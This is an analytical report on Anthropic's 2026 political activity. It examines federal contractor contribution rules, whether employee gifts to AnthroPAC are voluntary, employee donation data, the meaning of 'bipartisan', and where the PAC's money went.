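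The FEC counts an advertisement as an independent expenditure only if it expressly calls for a candidate's election or defeat. This one praises a candidate but asks viewers to make a phone call, so it probably doesn't qualify. If it had ended with "Re-elect Josh Gottheimer", a contractor's money could not legally have paid for it. Tax law has a separate test for political activity by a 501(c)(4), and Transformer noted that an advertisement like this one does not necessarily meet that test, because it does not directly tell viewers how to vote.

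In everyday use, the word "influence" in Anthropic's restriction covers more than either legal test. An advertisement telling voters in an election year that their state needs leaders like their congressman could well win him votes, but whether Anthropic's terms allow it depends on how they define influencing an election. If they use the FEC's definition, the restriction rules out much less than most readers of the July announcement would assume.

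Anthropic's money can also help with elections without paying for any campaigning, because a dollar from Anthropic for public education frees a dollar from another donor for campaigns. By April, Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs, and Transformer inferred from the restriction that the money came entirely from other, undisclosed donors.

The tax rules strengthen this effect. They are usually read to mean that a 501(c)(4) must spend less than half its money on campaigning. On that reading, if Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on education, it can spend almost $40 million of other donors' money on elections, even if it does no other educational work. Transformer cautioned that the practical limit may be well below half.

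This does not make Anthropic's gifts illegal. The ban covers indirect contributions, but Holman's example of a violation was a company that earmarks its gift for a super PAC, and Anthropic ruled out using its gifts for elections. The regulation does not treat another donor's money as the contractor's just because the contractor paid for something else.

### What a violation would cost

The FEC's penalties for breaking the ban have been small. Brown reviewed 17 cases the agency resolved over about five years and found that only nine led to a fine. The fines ranged from 9% to 24% of the illegal contribution, and in all nine cases the company got back at least part of its money. Suffolk Construction, for example, paid a $34,000 fine for giving $200,000 to a super PAC. The FEC rejected its defense that federal work was only a "small fraction" of its business, according to Wiley's *Pay to Play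 Federal Contractor Penalized for Prohibited Contributions to Super PAC*.

At the same rates, a $20 million violation would bring a fine of between $1.8 million and $4.8 million. This estimate is rough because the largest sum in Brown's review was $1 million. A violation would also have given the administration a new argument that Anthropic was untrustworthy, which might have hurt the company more than the fine.

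The FEC could not have imposed a fine in 2026. It had too few commissioners for a quorum, so it could not resolve enforcement cases or issue advisory opinions, according to its *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*. Its staff could still accept complaints, but without advisory opinions, Anthropic had no way to get a binding answer on whether its Pentagon agreement counted as a contract. On December 1, a Senate committee advanced two nominees to the commission on a party-line vote (Greenwood 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*), but the full Senate had yet to confirm them.

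## What makes an employee's contribution voluntary

When AnthroPAC registered, Bloomberg Government described employees' contributions to it as voluntary. The legal meaning of "voluntary" is narrower than the everyday one. The law bans threats and requires the employer to tell employees certain things, but it doesn't stop the employer from asking them for contributions.

### The legal test

Under the U.S. Code, a company PAC may not make contributions with money obtained through physical force, job discrimination or financial reprisals, or through the threat of any of these. It also may not use money that employees had to pay as a condition of employment. Anyone who asks an employee to contribute must tell them at the time that the PAC has a political purpose and that they may refuse without reprisal.

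The FEC's regulation, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Separate segregated funds* (2026), lets a company suggest an amount if it explains that the figure is only a suggestion, that employees may give more or less, and that the company won't favor or disadvantage anyone based on whether or how much they give. A compulsory payment remains compulsory even if the company would refund it on request.

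Anthropic could lawfully email its engineers to suggest giving $100 a month to AnthroPAC, as long as the email included all the required statements. It could not deduct $100 from everyone's pay and make those who objected request a refund.

Neither text prohibits managers from asking for contributions from employees whose pay and promotions they decide. An employee who refuses and then misses a promotion a year later would have trouble proving that the refusal was the reason. A contribution also counts as voluntary under the test if the employee gives in the hope of pleasing someone senior, although the company may not reward them for it.

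Privacy is limited too. When a company asks its hourly staff for contributions in writing, it may not learn who made small gifts. Salaried professionals, whom AnthroPAC may ask at any time, have no such protection. If they give through payroll, their employer knows how much. Once their gifts pass $200 in a calendar year, their names, employer and occupation appear in public records that any colleague can search. People who refused are harder to identify, because someone missing from these records may have given a smaller amount or may be a foreign national who isn't allowed to give.

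An employee who felt pressured could complain to the FEC, but without a quorum the agency could not have resolved the complaint in 2026.

### How common pressure from employers is

The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez surveyed 1,032 American employees by telephone in April 2015. He reported in The American Prospect that 11% had heard from their employer only about registering and voting, and 13% had heard about particular issues or candidates. About 7% of all workers, or 28% of those whose employers had contacted them about politics, had received messages that made them uncomfortable or that threatened economic retaliation, such as job losses or a plant closure.

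In a book on the subject, Hertel-Fernandez reported that nearly a third of workers worried about political retaliation by their employer and that one in six had seen it happen. Workers who feared losing their jobs were much more likely to say they had done what their employer asked.

Scholars Strategy Network's *When Bosses Recruit Employees into Politics*, a summary of the survey research, stresses that most workers contacted by their employers did not feel intimidated. It also notes that federal law does not protect employees who refuse a manager's political requests. The rules for company PACs are an exception because they protect employees who refuse to contribute.

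These findings are about a decade old and concern political messages of every kind, so they don't show how many people feel pressed to give to a company PAC. For Anthropic, the most useful result is the link between compliance and fear of losing a job. The Economic Policy Institute's *Power and politics in the U.S. workplace* reports a related pattern from a later survey, conducted in 2019. Of workers who said they could find a comparable job, 28% talked about politics with coworkers at least weekly, compared with 16% of those who said it would be very difficult to find one.

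Most of Anthropic's technical staff are probably among the employees who can more safely refuse a request to donate. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* describes pay packages at AI companies as often in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars and occasionally in the millions. An AI researcher risks less by refusing a request for $100 a month than a warehouse worker does. This is less true of recruiters and accounting staff, who also appear among AnthroPAC's donors. Even a researcher has a reason to stay on good terms with a manager if some of their stock is unvested.

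### Do Anthropic's employees follow their executives?

Employees can also take political cues from their bosses without anyone threatening them. In *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, Pho and Waldron (2026) described Anthropic's workers and executives as "walking in lockstep". But OpenAI's biggest employee donors gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores and groups backing him, although the company's president, Greg Brockman, wanted Bores to lose.

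Anthropic employees' agreement on which candidates to support is weak evidence of pressure, because people who already worry about AI safety are more likely to work there. Transformer found that staff at other organizations with similar concerns, such as the research group Redwood Research and the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gave to the same candidates. Anthropic has no power over their jobs. Transformer partly attributes the shared pattern of giving to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to put money and effort where they will do the most good.

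Employees had already made 302 donations, worth more than $880,000, by the end of March 2026. Dario Amodei made his largest gift, $1 million to the super PAC Public First, on May 4, so the dates don't suggest that employees were copying it. But they knew where the company stood, because it had announced its first $20 million for Public First Action in February.

When asked about employees' gifts to campaigns, an Anthropic spokesperson said that employees "make their own political donations as private citizens". Anthropic doesn't collect those gifts, but it does run AnthroPAC and ask employees to contribute to it.

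### What AnthroPAC raised, and from whom

AnthroPAC had reported $119,019 in receipts by late May, according to Transformer, and had not yet chosen any candidates to support. By October 14 its receipts had reached $403,937, about 70% of which came in after the earlier report.

Transformer's list of employee contributions contains 153 AnthroPAC donors. A third of them, 51 people, gave the maximum of $5,000, all but one in a single payment. Those 51 donors gave $255,000, or 71% of the $360,074 on the list.

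Another 26 donors gave $2,080 each in five payments, which works out to $416 a payment. Two of the 26 appear on the list twice, under different job titles. Twelve payments of $416 come to $4,992, just under the yearly cap, so these are almost certainly payroll deductions for people who want to give the maximum over a full year. The totals of five other donors support this. Each gave $1,872 in five payments, which is four payments of $416 and one of $208. An employee who is paid twice a month and signed up halfway through a month would give exactly that amount. None of these donors could reach the cap in 2026 at that rate, because the deductions started too late in the year.

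Many of the remaining donors gave $100 or $200 at a time. AnthroPAC could have suggested these amounts, which would be lawful with the required notices, or donors could have picked them because people tend to choose round numbers. Anthropic does not appear to have published the requests it sends to employees.

Three of the company's co-founders are on the donor list. Jack Clark and Sam McCandlish gave $5,000 each, and Jared Kaplan gave $2,080 in installments. Amodei is not on it. Of the 51 people who gave the maximum, 39 are technical staff. At least 21 of the 153 donors work in public policy, where a PAC is most directly useful. They might also find it most awkward to refuse, though only two gave the maximum.

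The share of Anthropic's employees who gave is hard to determine. The 153 names are a minimum, because the list leaves out about $44,000 of AnthroPAC's receipts. That money would represent at least 220 more donors if it all came from employees who gave no more than $200 each, but some of it probably came from people already on the list. For example, 18 donors are listed with three payments totaling $300, and some may have made unlisted payments before they passed the $200 threshold.

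A reasonable guess is that 150 to 400 employees gave. That would be 5% to 13% of staff if Anthropic had 3,000 employees, or about 3% to 7% if it had 6,000. Both headcounts are assumptions, and there would be more donors if many gifts were very small. Some employees are ineligible to give because they are foreign nationals, so the share of eligible staff who gave is higher than these percentages.

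Even at the top of that range, most employees did not give. This is the best public evidence that refusing is normal at Anthropic, but it doesn't rule out that a particular employee felt pressured by a manager.

### What employees gave on their own

Anthropic's employees gave far more money outside AnthroPAC than through it. The table shows the $5.29 million that Transformer lists in personal gifts to AI-related groups and a small number of candidates.

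| Recipient | Type | Amount from Anthropic employees |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Super PAC | $3,154,900 |
| Dream NYC | Super PAC | $790,000 |
| Defending Our Values PAC and Jobs and Democracy PAC | Super PACs | $205,000 |
| Alex Bores | House candidate, New York | $263,000 |
| Scott Wiener | House candidate, California | $202,199 |
| Manny Rutinel | House candidate, Colorado | $191,863 |
| Four other candidates | House and Senate | $123,100 |
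| AnthroPAC | Company PAC | $360,074 |

AnthroPAC received about 7% of this money and super PACs received 78%. Seven people, including Amodei, gave all of the super PAC money, so that total mostly reflects their wealth. AnthroPAC had more than twenty times as many donors, which makes it a better guide to how many employees take part in politics.

Most of the candidates' money also came from large gifts. In data through March, Transformer found that the median Anthropic employee who gave to campaigns had given $6,500 in total, and that the median gift was $3,500, the legal maximum for one election. The three biggest donors had given more than $146,000, $87,000 and $52,000.

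Bores was the primary author of New York's RAISE Act, and Wiener, a California state legislator, led the effort to pass SB 53 there. Both laws require transparency from AI developers. Rutinel is a Colorado state legislator. All seven candidates in the table are Democrats.

Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists Amodei's $1 million gift to the super PAC on May 4, followed by $2,149,900 from four other Anthropic employees between June 8 and June 11. Another employee gave $5,000 later in June. Anthropic employees supplied more than 92% of the committee's receipts that quarter. Four large gifts in four days suggest that someone made a coordinated appeal, but the report can't show whether it came from the super PAC, a colleague or anyone in management. Public First filed the report on July 15, so the four could not have learned of Amodei's gift from public records.

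Employees also gave in state elections, which FEC records leave out. In *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*, Beale (2026) found that employees gave while legislators there were considering AI safety rules. In August alone, they gave nearly $10,000 to Ron Mariano, the speaker of the Massachusetts House, and about $9,000 to Aaron Michlewitz, who chairs its Ways and Means Committee, according to NewBostonPost's *Anthropic Employees Give Ron Mariano Nearly $10,000* (2026). Several gifts to the same two powerful legislators in one month look more like an organized effort to influence a bill than separate decisions by admirers, though they may still have been entirely voluntary.

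### Why published totals differ

Published totals for Anthropic employees' giving differ mainly because they count different recipients. Transformer's $5.29 million covers only 12 recipients. It omits, for example, co-founder Tom Brown's gifts to Republicans. *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026) identifies some of those gifts from state databases. Transformer's earlier count of more than $880,000 through March exceeds the $780,162 total for all seven candidates on its later list, probably because the earlier count included recipients the list leaves out.

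Totals also depend on the date of the latest filing. An article from May could report $186,000 in employee gifts to Bores, but the total later rose to $263,000. The date matters even more for super PAC gifts, since a count that stopped in March would miss all the money employees gave to Public First.

Employer data is another source of error, because campaigns and committees report what donors tell them. Transformer found $17,500 in donations listed under OpenAI from someone who had left for Anthropic in 2024. Transformer's current list records one employee's gifts to Dream NYC under two versions of the same name, so anyone counting names would count that donor twice.

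News reports sometimes attribute an employee's political contribution to the employer. The Washington Examiner wrote that Public First had received $5,000 "from Anthropic rival OpenAI", but Public First's own report attributes the money to an OpenAI employee. The same mistake about AnthroPAC would misrepresent employees' contributions as corporate money.

### Who chooses the candidates

An employee who gives $3,500 directly to Bores chooses who gets the money. If the employee gives it to AnthroPAC instead, a bipartisan board controls it, and it may go to candidates the employee would never have supported.

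In 2026, none of the 81 candidates on Transformer's list of AnthroPAC's recipients was among the seven in the table above. Timing is part of the reason, since AnthroPAC had not picked any candidates by late May and Bores lost a primary in June. But the board could have supported others in the table, such as the two Senate candidates in Michigan before their primary. Employees gave those two a combined $91,600.

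Of the 51 people who gave AnthroPAC the maximum, 26 also gave to Bores, Wiener or Rutinel. They evidently did not see the PAC as a substitute for backing their own candidates. The contribution limits are separate, so giving to the PAC did not reduce what they could give to a candidate. Someone may want to elect a particular legislator and also want Anthropic to have good relations with Congress.

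Donors to a super PAC give up some control too. Public First bought no election advertising in the second quarter and gave $3.3 million to other political committees. Amodei chose a group with a clear position on AI regulation, but other people decided which races the money would affect. AnthroPAC's donors had less information, because Anthropic had not published the board's members or its rules for choosing candidates.

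The rules allow Anthropic to let contributors choose the candidates, but it has not announced such an arrangement. Employees who dislike the board's choices can stop contributing, but Anthropic has not announced a way for them to influence how AnthroPAC spends what they have already given.

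## What "bipartisan" means, and why the promise was doubted

A board chooses which candidates receive AnthroPAC donors' money, so the promise that the committee would be bipartisan gave employees some idea of where their money might go. It was also a signal to Washington that Anthropic wanted good relations with both parties, but several of President Trump's allies said within hours that they didn't believe it. A PAC can be bipartisan in at least five ways, and can easily meet one standard while failing another.

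### Five meanings of the word

| Meaning | What it requires | Part of the reported promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed board | Republicans and Democrats both sit on the board that oversees the PAC | Yes |
| Recipients in both parties | Each party gets some of the money | Yes |
| Equal numbers | The PAC supports as many Republicans as Democrats | No |
| Equal dollars | Each party gets the same total | No |
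| Equal help in close races | The money improves both parties' chances equally where either could win | No |

Suppose a PAC gives $1,000 each to 40 Republicans in safe seats and $5,000 each to eight Democrats in races that either side could win. Each party gets $40,000. But the PAC has supported five times as many Republicans as Democrats, and all the help that might change a result has gone to Democrats, because the Republicans would have won anyway. Critics from either party could use correct figures to call this PAC biased.

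Anthropic's reported promise covers only the two standards that are easiest to meet. Neither The Hill nor Bloomberg Government mentioned a ratio between the parties. If the promise is taken literally, one check to a Republican and one to a Democrat would fulfill the part about candidates. AnthroPAC has since given to both parties.

The part about the board is nearly as vague. A five-person board with one Republican would be mixed, but the other four could always outvote that member. It is also unclear what would make someone a Republican. Voter registration, past contributions and a job in a Republican administration are all possible tests, and they don't always agree. Since Anthropic hasn't named the members, outsiders can't apply any of them.

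### The doubts on April 3

The people who objected on the day of the filing included David Sacks, Katie Miller and Alex Bruesewitz. Sacks is a venture capitalist who had served as Trump's AI and crypto czar. Miller is a podcast host and former Trump administration official married to Stephen Miller, a White House deputy chief of staff. Bruesewitz is a political adviser to Trump.

Sacks had already quarreled with the company over regulation. In October 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", that warned that AI systems are unpredictable. Sacks called it "fearmongering" that was hurting AI startups, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026). The doubts about the PAC therefore came from an opponent in a policy fight, though that doesn't make them wrong.

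The doubters' argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People tied to Anthropic have given more than $200 million since 2020, and 99.8% of it went to Democrats.
2. The way these people gave in the past predicts how AnthroPAC will give.
3. AnthroPAC will therefore support Democrats, and the promise to support both parties is empty.

The conclusion is more fairly read as a prediction that AnthroPAC would give nearly everything to Democrats and add a few Republicans for show, since a single gift to a Republican would refute the literal version. The prediction was worth taking seriously in April, when the committee had not yet given any money. How good it was depends on who the "people tied to Anthropic" are and whether they have anything to do with the PAC.

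### Who gave the $200 million

The conservative news site Breitbart attributed $110 million of the total to Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic, and $20 million to Reed Hastings, a Netflix co-founder who sits on Anthropic's board. Anthropic's employees gave $998,000, and 82% of that went to Democrats.

These three figures add up to about $131 million, so at least $69 million of the claimed $200 million, more than a third, must have come from other people. Moskovitz accounts for up to 55% of the total, and employees for about half of one percent. If every employee had given only to Republicans, the Democratic share would still have been above 99%. The 99.8% figure is therefore almost no evidence of the politics of the people who work at Anthropic.

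An earlier version of the claim appeared in 2025, in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats before firm’s federal AI vendor list*. The article questioned the administration's decision to approve Anthropic as a supplier of AI to federal agencies. It put gifts to Democrats from the company's chief executive, board members and investors at more than $174 million "in recent election cycles". The amounts it attached to names were much smaller:

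- $38 million from Moskovitz to a super PAC supporting Kamala Harris in 2024
- more than $20 million from Hastings, including $7 million to a pro-Harris super PAC
- $5.6 million from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, to Joe Biden's 2020 campaign
- more than $214,000 from Dario Amodei

That comes to about $64 million, which leaves $110 million not tied to a named gift. The article also lists Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as an early investor and Democratic donor, but gives no amount for him.

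The description of the donors changed as the figure was repeated. An unnamed former Trump official told the same newspaper that "Anthropic and its backers" had put more than $175 million into Democratic campaigns, although the article attributes none of the money to the company. By April 2026 the figure had passed $200 million. The later total looks like an update of the earlier one, since Moskovitz and Hastings are prominent in both, but no published calculation connects the two totals.

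Many of the gifts also came before the donor had any connection with Anthropic. The count starts in 2020, but the company was founded in 2021. Bankman-Fried supported Biden's campaign before Anthropic existed. Amodei gave $5,000 to the Biden Victory Group in 2020, when he was vice president of research at OpenAI, according to the Washington Examiner. Hastings made the $20 million in gifts before he joined Anthropic's board in May 2025. The case for counting Moskovitz is stronger, because he was already an investor when he gave the $38 million in 2024. But any part of his $110 million that dates from the 2020 campaign also predates the company.

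Moskovitz and Hastings are unlikely sources of AnthroPAC's money, because neither is an employee and the promise was that only employees would fund the committee. Moskovitz also doesn't appear to have a formal role in running Anthropic. The Information's chart of the company's leadership, updated on May 18, 2026, doesn't show him among the directors or the members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that helps choose the directors.

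The concern about Hastings is harder to dismiss, because a company may control its PAC and he helps govern Anthropic. His past donations could therefore be a reason to watch AnthroPAC closely, although there is no public evidence that he has any part in choosing its recipients.

Of the $200 million, the $998,000 from employees is the most directly relevant to AnthroPAC. About $818,000 of it went to Democrats. The other $180,000 may have gone to committees tied to neither party as well as to Republicans. A more accurate first premise would be that Anthropic's employees have given about $1 million, roughly four-fifths of it to Democrats. By that measure, the workforce still leans clearly toward Democrats. Employees' personal gifts in 2026 to candidates such as Alex Bores and Scott Wiener fit the same pattern.

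### Do donors' politics predict a company PAC's giving?

The second premise has a long record of evidence against it, because company PACs usually behave differently from the people behind them.

*Avenues of influence* (Bonica, 2016) compared political giving by corporate executives and directors with giving by company PACs. It matched 4,493 chief executives and directors of Fortune 500 companies, as of July 2012, with records of political contributions going back to 1979, and found that 83% had given. In a typical election, well over three-quarters of the money from executives and directors came from strong partisans, meaning donors who had previously given at least 90% of their contributions to one party. Strong partisans accounted for only 2% to 3% of the money given by company PACs.

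Bonica also tested whether ideology or power better explained each donor's gifts. Under the first explanation, donors give to candidates whose ideology is close to their own. Under the second, they give to candidates who hold power or are likely to win it: incumbents, members of the majority party, committee chairs and holders of safe seats. Power was the better explanation for 680 of the 1,193 company PACs and ideology for 111, and the test couldn't tell which was better for the rest. Among executives and directors, ideology was the better explanation for 397 and power for 27.

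Company PACs' giving also shifted with control of Congress. Republicans received 65% of the PACs' money in the 2006 elections, when they held the majority. After Democrats won both chambers, the PACs split their money about evenly between the parties in each of the next two elections. Executives and directors, by contrast, gave more when their preferred party was out of power.

Bonica's data stop in 2012 and cover much older and larger companies than Anthropic. The large technology companies are a closer match, and their workers have leaned even further toward Democrats than Anthropic's. Fox Business' *Tech heavyweights and rank-and-file divided on Trump vs Harris* reported 2024 presidential campaign donations from employees, owners and their immediate families. Harris received about 90% of the money given to either her or Trump at Amazon, 93% at Microsoft and more than 97% at Google's parent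 company, Alphabet. These percentages aren't strictly comparable with Anthropic's 82%, which covers several years and many kinds of recipients, but they show that a mostly Democratic staff is normal in the industry.

In the 2020 elections, the PACs of Google, Amazon and Facebook nevertheless each split their contributions nearly equally between Democratic and Republican candidates and state campaign committees, according to The Markup's *Big Tech's Year of Big Political Spending* (2020). Amazon's PAC gave $2 million, Google's about $1.9 million and Facebook's just under $525,000. None of the three gave to a presidential campaign. Andrew Mayersohn, a researcher at the Center for Responsive Politics, told The Markup that business PACs probably give mainly to gain access to powerful legislators, which would explain why most of their money goes to incumbents.

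In April 2026 Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress, so a company PAC that wanted access had to give to some of them, whatever its donors thought. Anthropic had another reason to give to Republicans, since the administration had just tried to cut it off from federal business. The record of other company PACs therefore suggested the opposite of what Sacks, Miller and Bruesewitz predicted.

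The same record is a reason not to expect too much from a "bipartisan" PAC. Bonica found that nearly all company PACs strongly favor incumbents and safe seats, so most do little for either party in close races. Business PACs also don't usually split their money equally between the parties. In a political science data set covering 1990 to 2016, the average business PAC gave about 61% of its money to Republicans.

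### What an even split costs with Democratic donors

That data set comes from Li (2018), *How Internal Constraints Shape Interest Group Activities*, which is the best support for the doubters' second premise. Li found that donors affect a PAC's choices, because they can stop giving when it supports the other side.

*How Internal Constraints Shape Interest Group Activities* first used records of actual contributions to follow individual donors over time. Donors were less likely to give to their PAC in elections when it favored the party they opposed. In one model in the paper's online appendix, when a PAC raises the Republican share of its gifts by 25 percentage points, the chance that a purely Democratic donor contributes falls by about two percentage points relative to a purely Republican one. The effect is modest, but the average chance of contributing in any one election was only 15%.

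Li then ran an experiment with people who had recently given to PACs. Each read fundraising letters that listed nine fictitious candidates, with the party labels varied at random, and wrote down how much they would give. The amounts fell by almost 30% when the lists tilted toward the party the donor opposed, as Li explained in the Facts About PACs Podcast's *Internal Dynamics of Business PAC Fundraising* (2021). About three in four donors could also name the party that had received most of their real PAC's money.

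The podcast belongs to a trade association for business PACs, and its host reasonably objected that real fundraising letters don't look like the ones in the experiment. A list of candidates with their parties draws attention to party affiliation, which a PAC manager would rather not stress, so the experiment may overstate how donors react to an ordinary request. But the contribution records, which don't depend on an artificial letter, show an effect in the same direction.

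The appendix includes a formula, based on the experiment, for estimating what a different party split would do to a donor's gift. Leaving out a $1 adjustment that handles gifts of zero, it is:

new gift = old gift × e^(3.096 × *p* × *d*)

Here *p* is the donor's own record, from −0.5 for someone who has given only to Democrats to +0.5 for someone who has given only to Republicans, and *d* is the change in the Republican share of the PAC's contributions. For example, a donor who has given only to Democrats might give $1,000 to a PAC that did the same. If the PAC switched to an even split, *d* would be 0.5 and the exponent −0.774, so the expected gift would fall to about $460.

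The formula is only a rough guide to AnthroPAC, which never had an all-Democratic period to compare with. The donors in the study also didn't work at a company that the president had publicly attacked. Some Anthropic employees may give anyway because they see gifts to Republicans as a way to protect the company. Still, the formula suggests that an even split could cost a committee that depends on Democratic donors a lot of money.

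Li describes the PAC's problem with a simple model. What a PAC gets from its contributions equals the value of each dollar, which depends on how well the party split matches the balance of power, multiplied by the number of dollars it can raise, which depends on how well the split suits its donors:

total return = value per dollar × dollars raised

The best split is usually a compromise between access and fundraising. In a Republican Congress, a PAC funded by Democratic employees should give Republicans less than it would if it cared only about access, but more than if it cared only about fundraising. It should keep shifting money toward Republicans until a further shift would reduce fundraising by the same percentage as it would raise the value of each dollar.

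Google went through this conflict. Li found that about nine in ten of its employees who gave to politicians had only ever supported Democrats. After Republicans took control of both chambers of Congress, Google's PAC shifted money toward them, and many employees objected. Li thinks technology workers are especially willing to complain because they tend to be well informed and have more bargaining power with their employers than most people. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to AI researchers.

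Some Republicans are also harder to support than others. On January 6, 2021, Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol and 147 Republican members of Congress voted to object to the count of electoral votes. Li and DiSalvo write in *Will Big Business Protect Democracy?* that companies then came under "tremendous pressure" to stop contributing to those members. AnthroPAC could avoid these members and still keep its promise to give to both parties, but excluding many Republicans would make it harder to find ones with influence.

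Donors' reactions usually take time to show. AnthroPAC had no recipients when many employees signed up, so they gave based on its promise to be bipartisan. They can now look up where their money went. If Li's findings hold at Anthropic, some Democrats who signed up for payroll deductions may cancel them in 2027.

### Amodei's record on Trump

The doubters could also point to Amodei's known opposition to Trump. Before the 2024 election, Amodei endorsed Harris and, in a since-deleted Facebook post, compared Trump to a "feudal warlord". He has also called Trump a "serious and legitimate threat to the rule of law". The Washington Examiner reported these remarks along with his gifts of more than $214,000 to Democrats. The recipients included Hillary Clinton, so some of the gifts probably date from 2016 or earlier, well before he ran Anthropic.

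Amodei's policy record is less one-sided. In June 2025 he argued in The New York Times against the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws then in Trump's budget bill, and proposed a national transparency standard instead. But Anthropic supported the White House's AI Action Plan, published an energy report that called for faster permits, as the administration wanted, and signed Trump's pledge on AI education. Amodei also appeared with the president at an energy event in Pittsburgh. A former Trump official quoted in the same article nevertheless called the company "a safe haven for Biden officials". Two of its senior staff, Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, had worked in Biden's White House.

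In an internal message in February 2026, Amodei reportedly blamed the Pentagon's hostility partly on Anthropic's lack of support for Trump. A critic could take this as confirmation that he saw the president's circle as corrupt and would not want to fund Republicans. But believing that the lack of support had contributed to the hostility also gave him a practical reason to start funding some, so the message fits a plan to support Republicans at least as well as a plan to avoid them.

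Amodei's opinion of Trump also isn't his opinion of every Republican. The party's legislators disagreed with one another about AI, and the Senate's 99-to-1 vote against the moratorium required nearly every Republican senator. *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) reports that by October, even the relationship with Trump had improved enough for the president to say he liked Amodei.

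### A Trump official on the company's board

On February 13, 2026, Anthropic named Chris Liddell to its board of directors. Liddell had been deputy White House chief of staff for policy coordination in Trump's first term and, before that, an executive at Microsoft and General Motors. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) noted his key role in taking General Motors public. That experience is useful to a company that might want to go public itself, so politics may have been only part of his appeal.

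The timing of the appointment counts in Anthropic's favor, because it came two weeks before the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation and so wasn't a reaction to it. The appointment also came one day after the company announced its first $20 million for Public First Action, a group whose aims the White House disliked. Anthropic was trying to win over Republicans while paying for a campaign against the administration's approach to AI. It had already hired both Republican and Democratic lobbying firms.

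After Liddell's appointment, Anthropic's corporate board had members with ties to each party. Anthropic lists both him and Hastings among its seven directors. But the bipartisan board in The Hill's report oversees the PAC, not the company. Anthropic hasn't announced that anyone serves on both boards, so Liddell's seat on the corporate board isn't evidence that the PAC's board includes Republicans.

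### Tom Brown's turn to the Republicans

Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder with an estimated fortune of $15.5 billion, broke most clearly with the pattern of Democratic giving. Before 2026, he had made three federal contributions, all to Democrats: $35 to Bernie Sanders in 2016, $250 to a congressional candidate in Virginia in 2021, and $2,900 in 2022 to Carrick Flynn, an Oregon candidate supported by effective altruists.

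In 2026 Brown gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC. Shultz searched state records and found that he also gave $5,300 to the campaign of Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator running for governor of Tennessee. He appears to have given another $25,000 to Project Red TX, which recruits Republican candidates for local office in Texas, although that donor listed his occupation as "engineer". Even without the Texas gift, Brown gave Republicans about 80 times as much in 2026 as he had given Democrats in the previous decade. His wife, Michelle Valentine, started giving to Republicans in April 2026, the month Anthropic registered AnthroPAC, and made more than half a dozen maximum donations.

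Shultz considers this a "conveniently timed rebrand". Brown had become Anthropic's main contact with the White House and had reportedly helped calm its relations with the administration. The Wall Street Journal reported that the couple had privately described themselves as allies of the Republican Party who wanted to build relationships in Washington. Conviction and business interest would lead to the same checks, so the records can't show which mattered more.

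The Blackburn gifts suggest that Brown wasn't alone. Other Anthropic executives and employees, including some whom Shultz calls "ostensibly liberal", gave to Blackburn in a single week in late June, which looks like the result of a fundraiser. Blackburn sits on several Senate subcommittees that deal with technology. In this case, employees' past party preferences were a poor guide to their gifts, even though they were spending their own money outside the PAC.

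Most of Brown's giving wasn't public in April, so it doesn't show that the doubters were careless. But one wealthy donor can distort a total of gifts by everyone connected with a company. Brown's $250,000 gift to the Senate Leadership Fund is more than the $180,000 that all Anthropic employees had given to anyone other than Democrats in Breitbart's count, so it could noticeably change the employees' percentage. Moskovitz dominates the $200 million in the same way. AnthroPAC is less exposed to this problem because nobody may give it more than $5,000 a year, and Brown isn't on Transformer's list of its donors.

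## Where AnthroPAC's money went in 2026

AnthroPAC gave almost equally to Republicans and Democrats in 2026. Transformer lists $198,250 in contributions to the campaigns of 81 politicians: $104,000 to 43 Republicans and $94,250 to 38 Democrats. The committee gave another $123,500 to party committees, caucus groups and other PACs.

Republicans received 52% of the money AnthroPAC gave to candidates, though some Trump allies had expected nearly all of it to go to Democrats. That share is lower than the 61% that the average business PAC gave Republicans in Li's data, even though Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress in 2026. AnthroPAC's reliance on Democratic donors may explain the difference, as Li's model would predict, but a single PAC is weak evidence for the model.

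### The 81 campaigns

| Total per candidate | Republicans | Democrats | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7,500 | 1 | 0 | James Risch (R) |
| $3,500 | 10 | 15 | Tom Emmer (R), Jay Obernolte (R), Chuck Schumer (D), Adam Schiff (D) |
| $2,500 | 16 | 6 | Tom Cotton (R), Zach Nunn (R), Mark Warner (D) |
| $2,000 | 4 | 5 | Dave McCormick (R), Zoe Lofgren (D) |
| $1,500 | 3 | 7 | Mike Rounds (R), Derek Tran (D) |
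| $1,250 | 0 | 5 | Henry Cuellar (D), Don Davis (D) |
| $1,000 | 9 | 0 | Julia Letlow (R), Kevin Hern (R) |

The median was $2,500 for both parties, and the average was $2,419 for a Republican and $2,480 for a Democrat. Republicans got more in total only because AnthroPAC supported more of them.

Democrats were more likely than Republicans to get $3,500, which until October was the most AnthroPAC could give a candidate for one election. Fifteen of the 38 Democrats did, compared with 10 of the 43 Republicans. Only Republicans received $1,000, and only Democrats received $1,250. AnthroPAC seems to have set standard amounts for batches of candidates, perhaps separately for each party.

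At least 80 of the 81 were already members of Congress. Two of them, Kevin Hern of Oklahoma and Julia Letlow of Louisiana, were House members running for the Senate. Super PACs on both sides of the fight over AI rules supported Hern, according to Transformer's *OK Senate*. Transformer's *LA Senate* showed Letlow's race going to a runoff.

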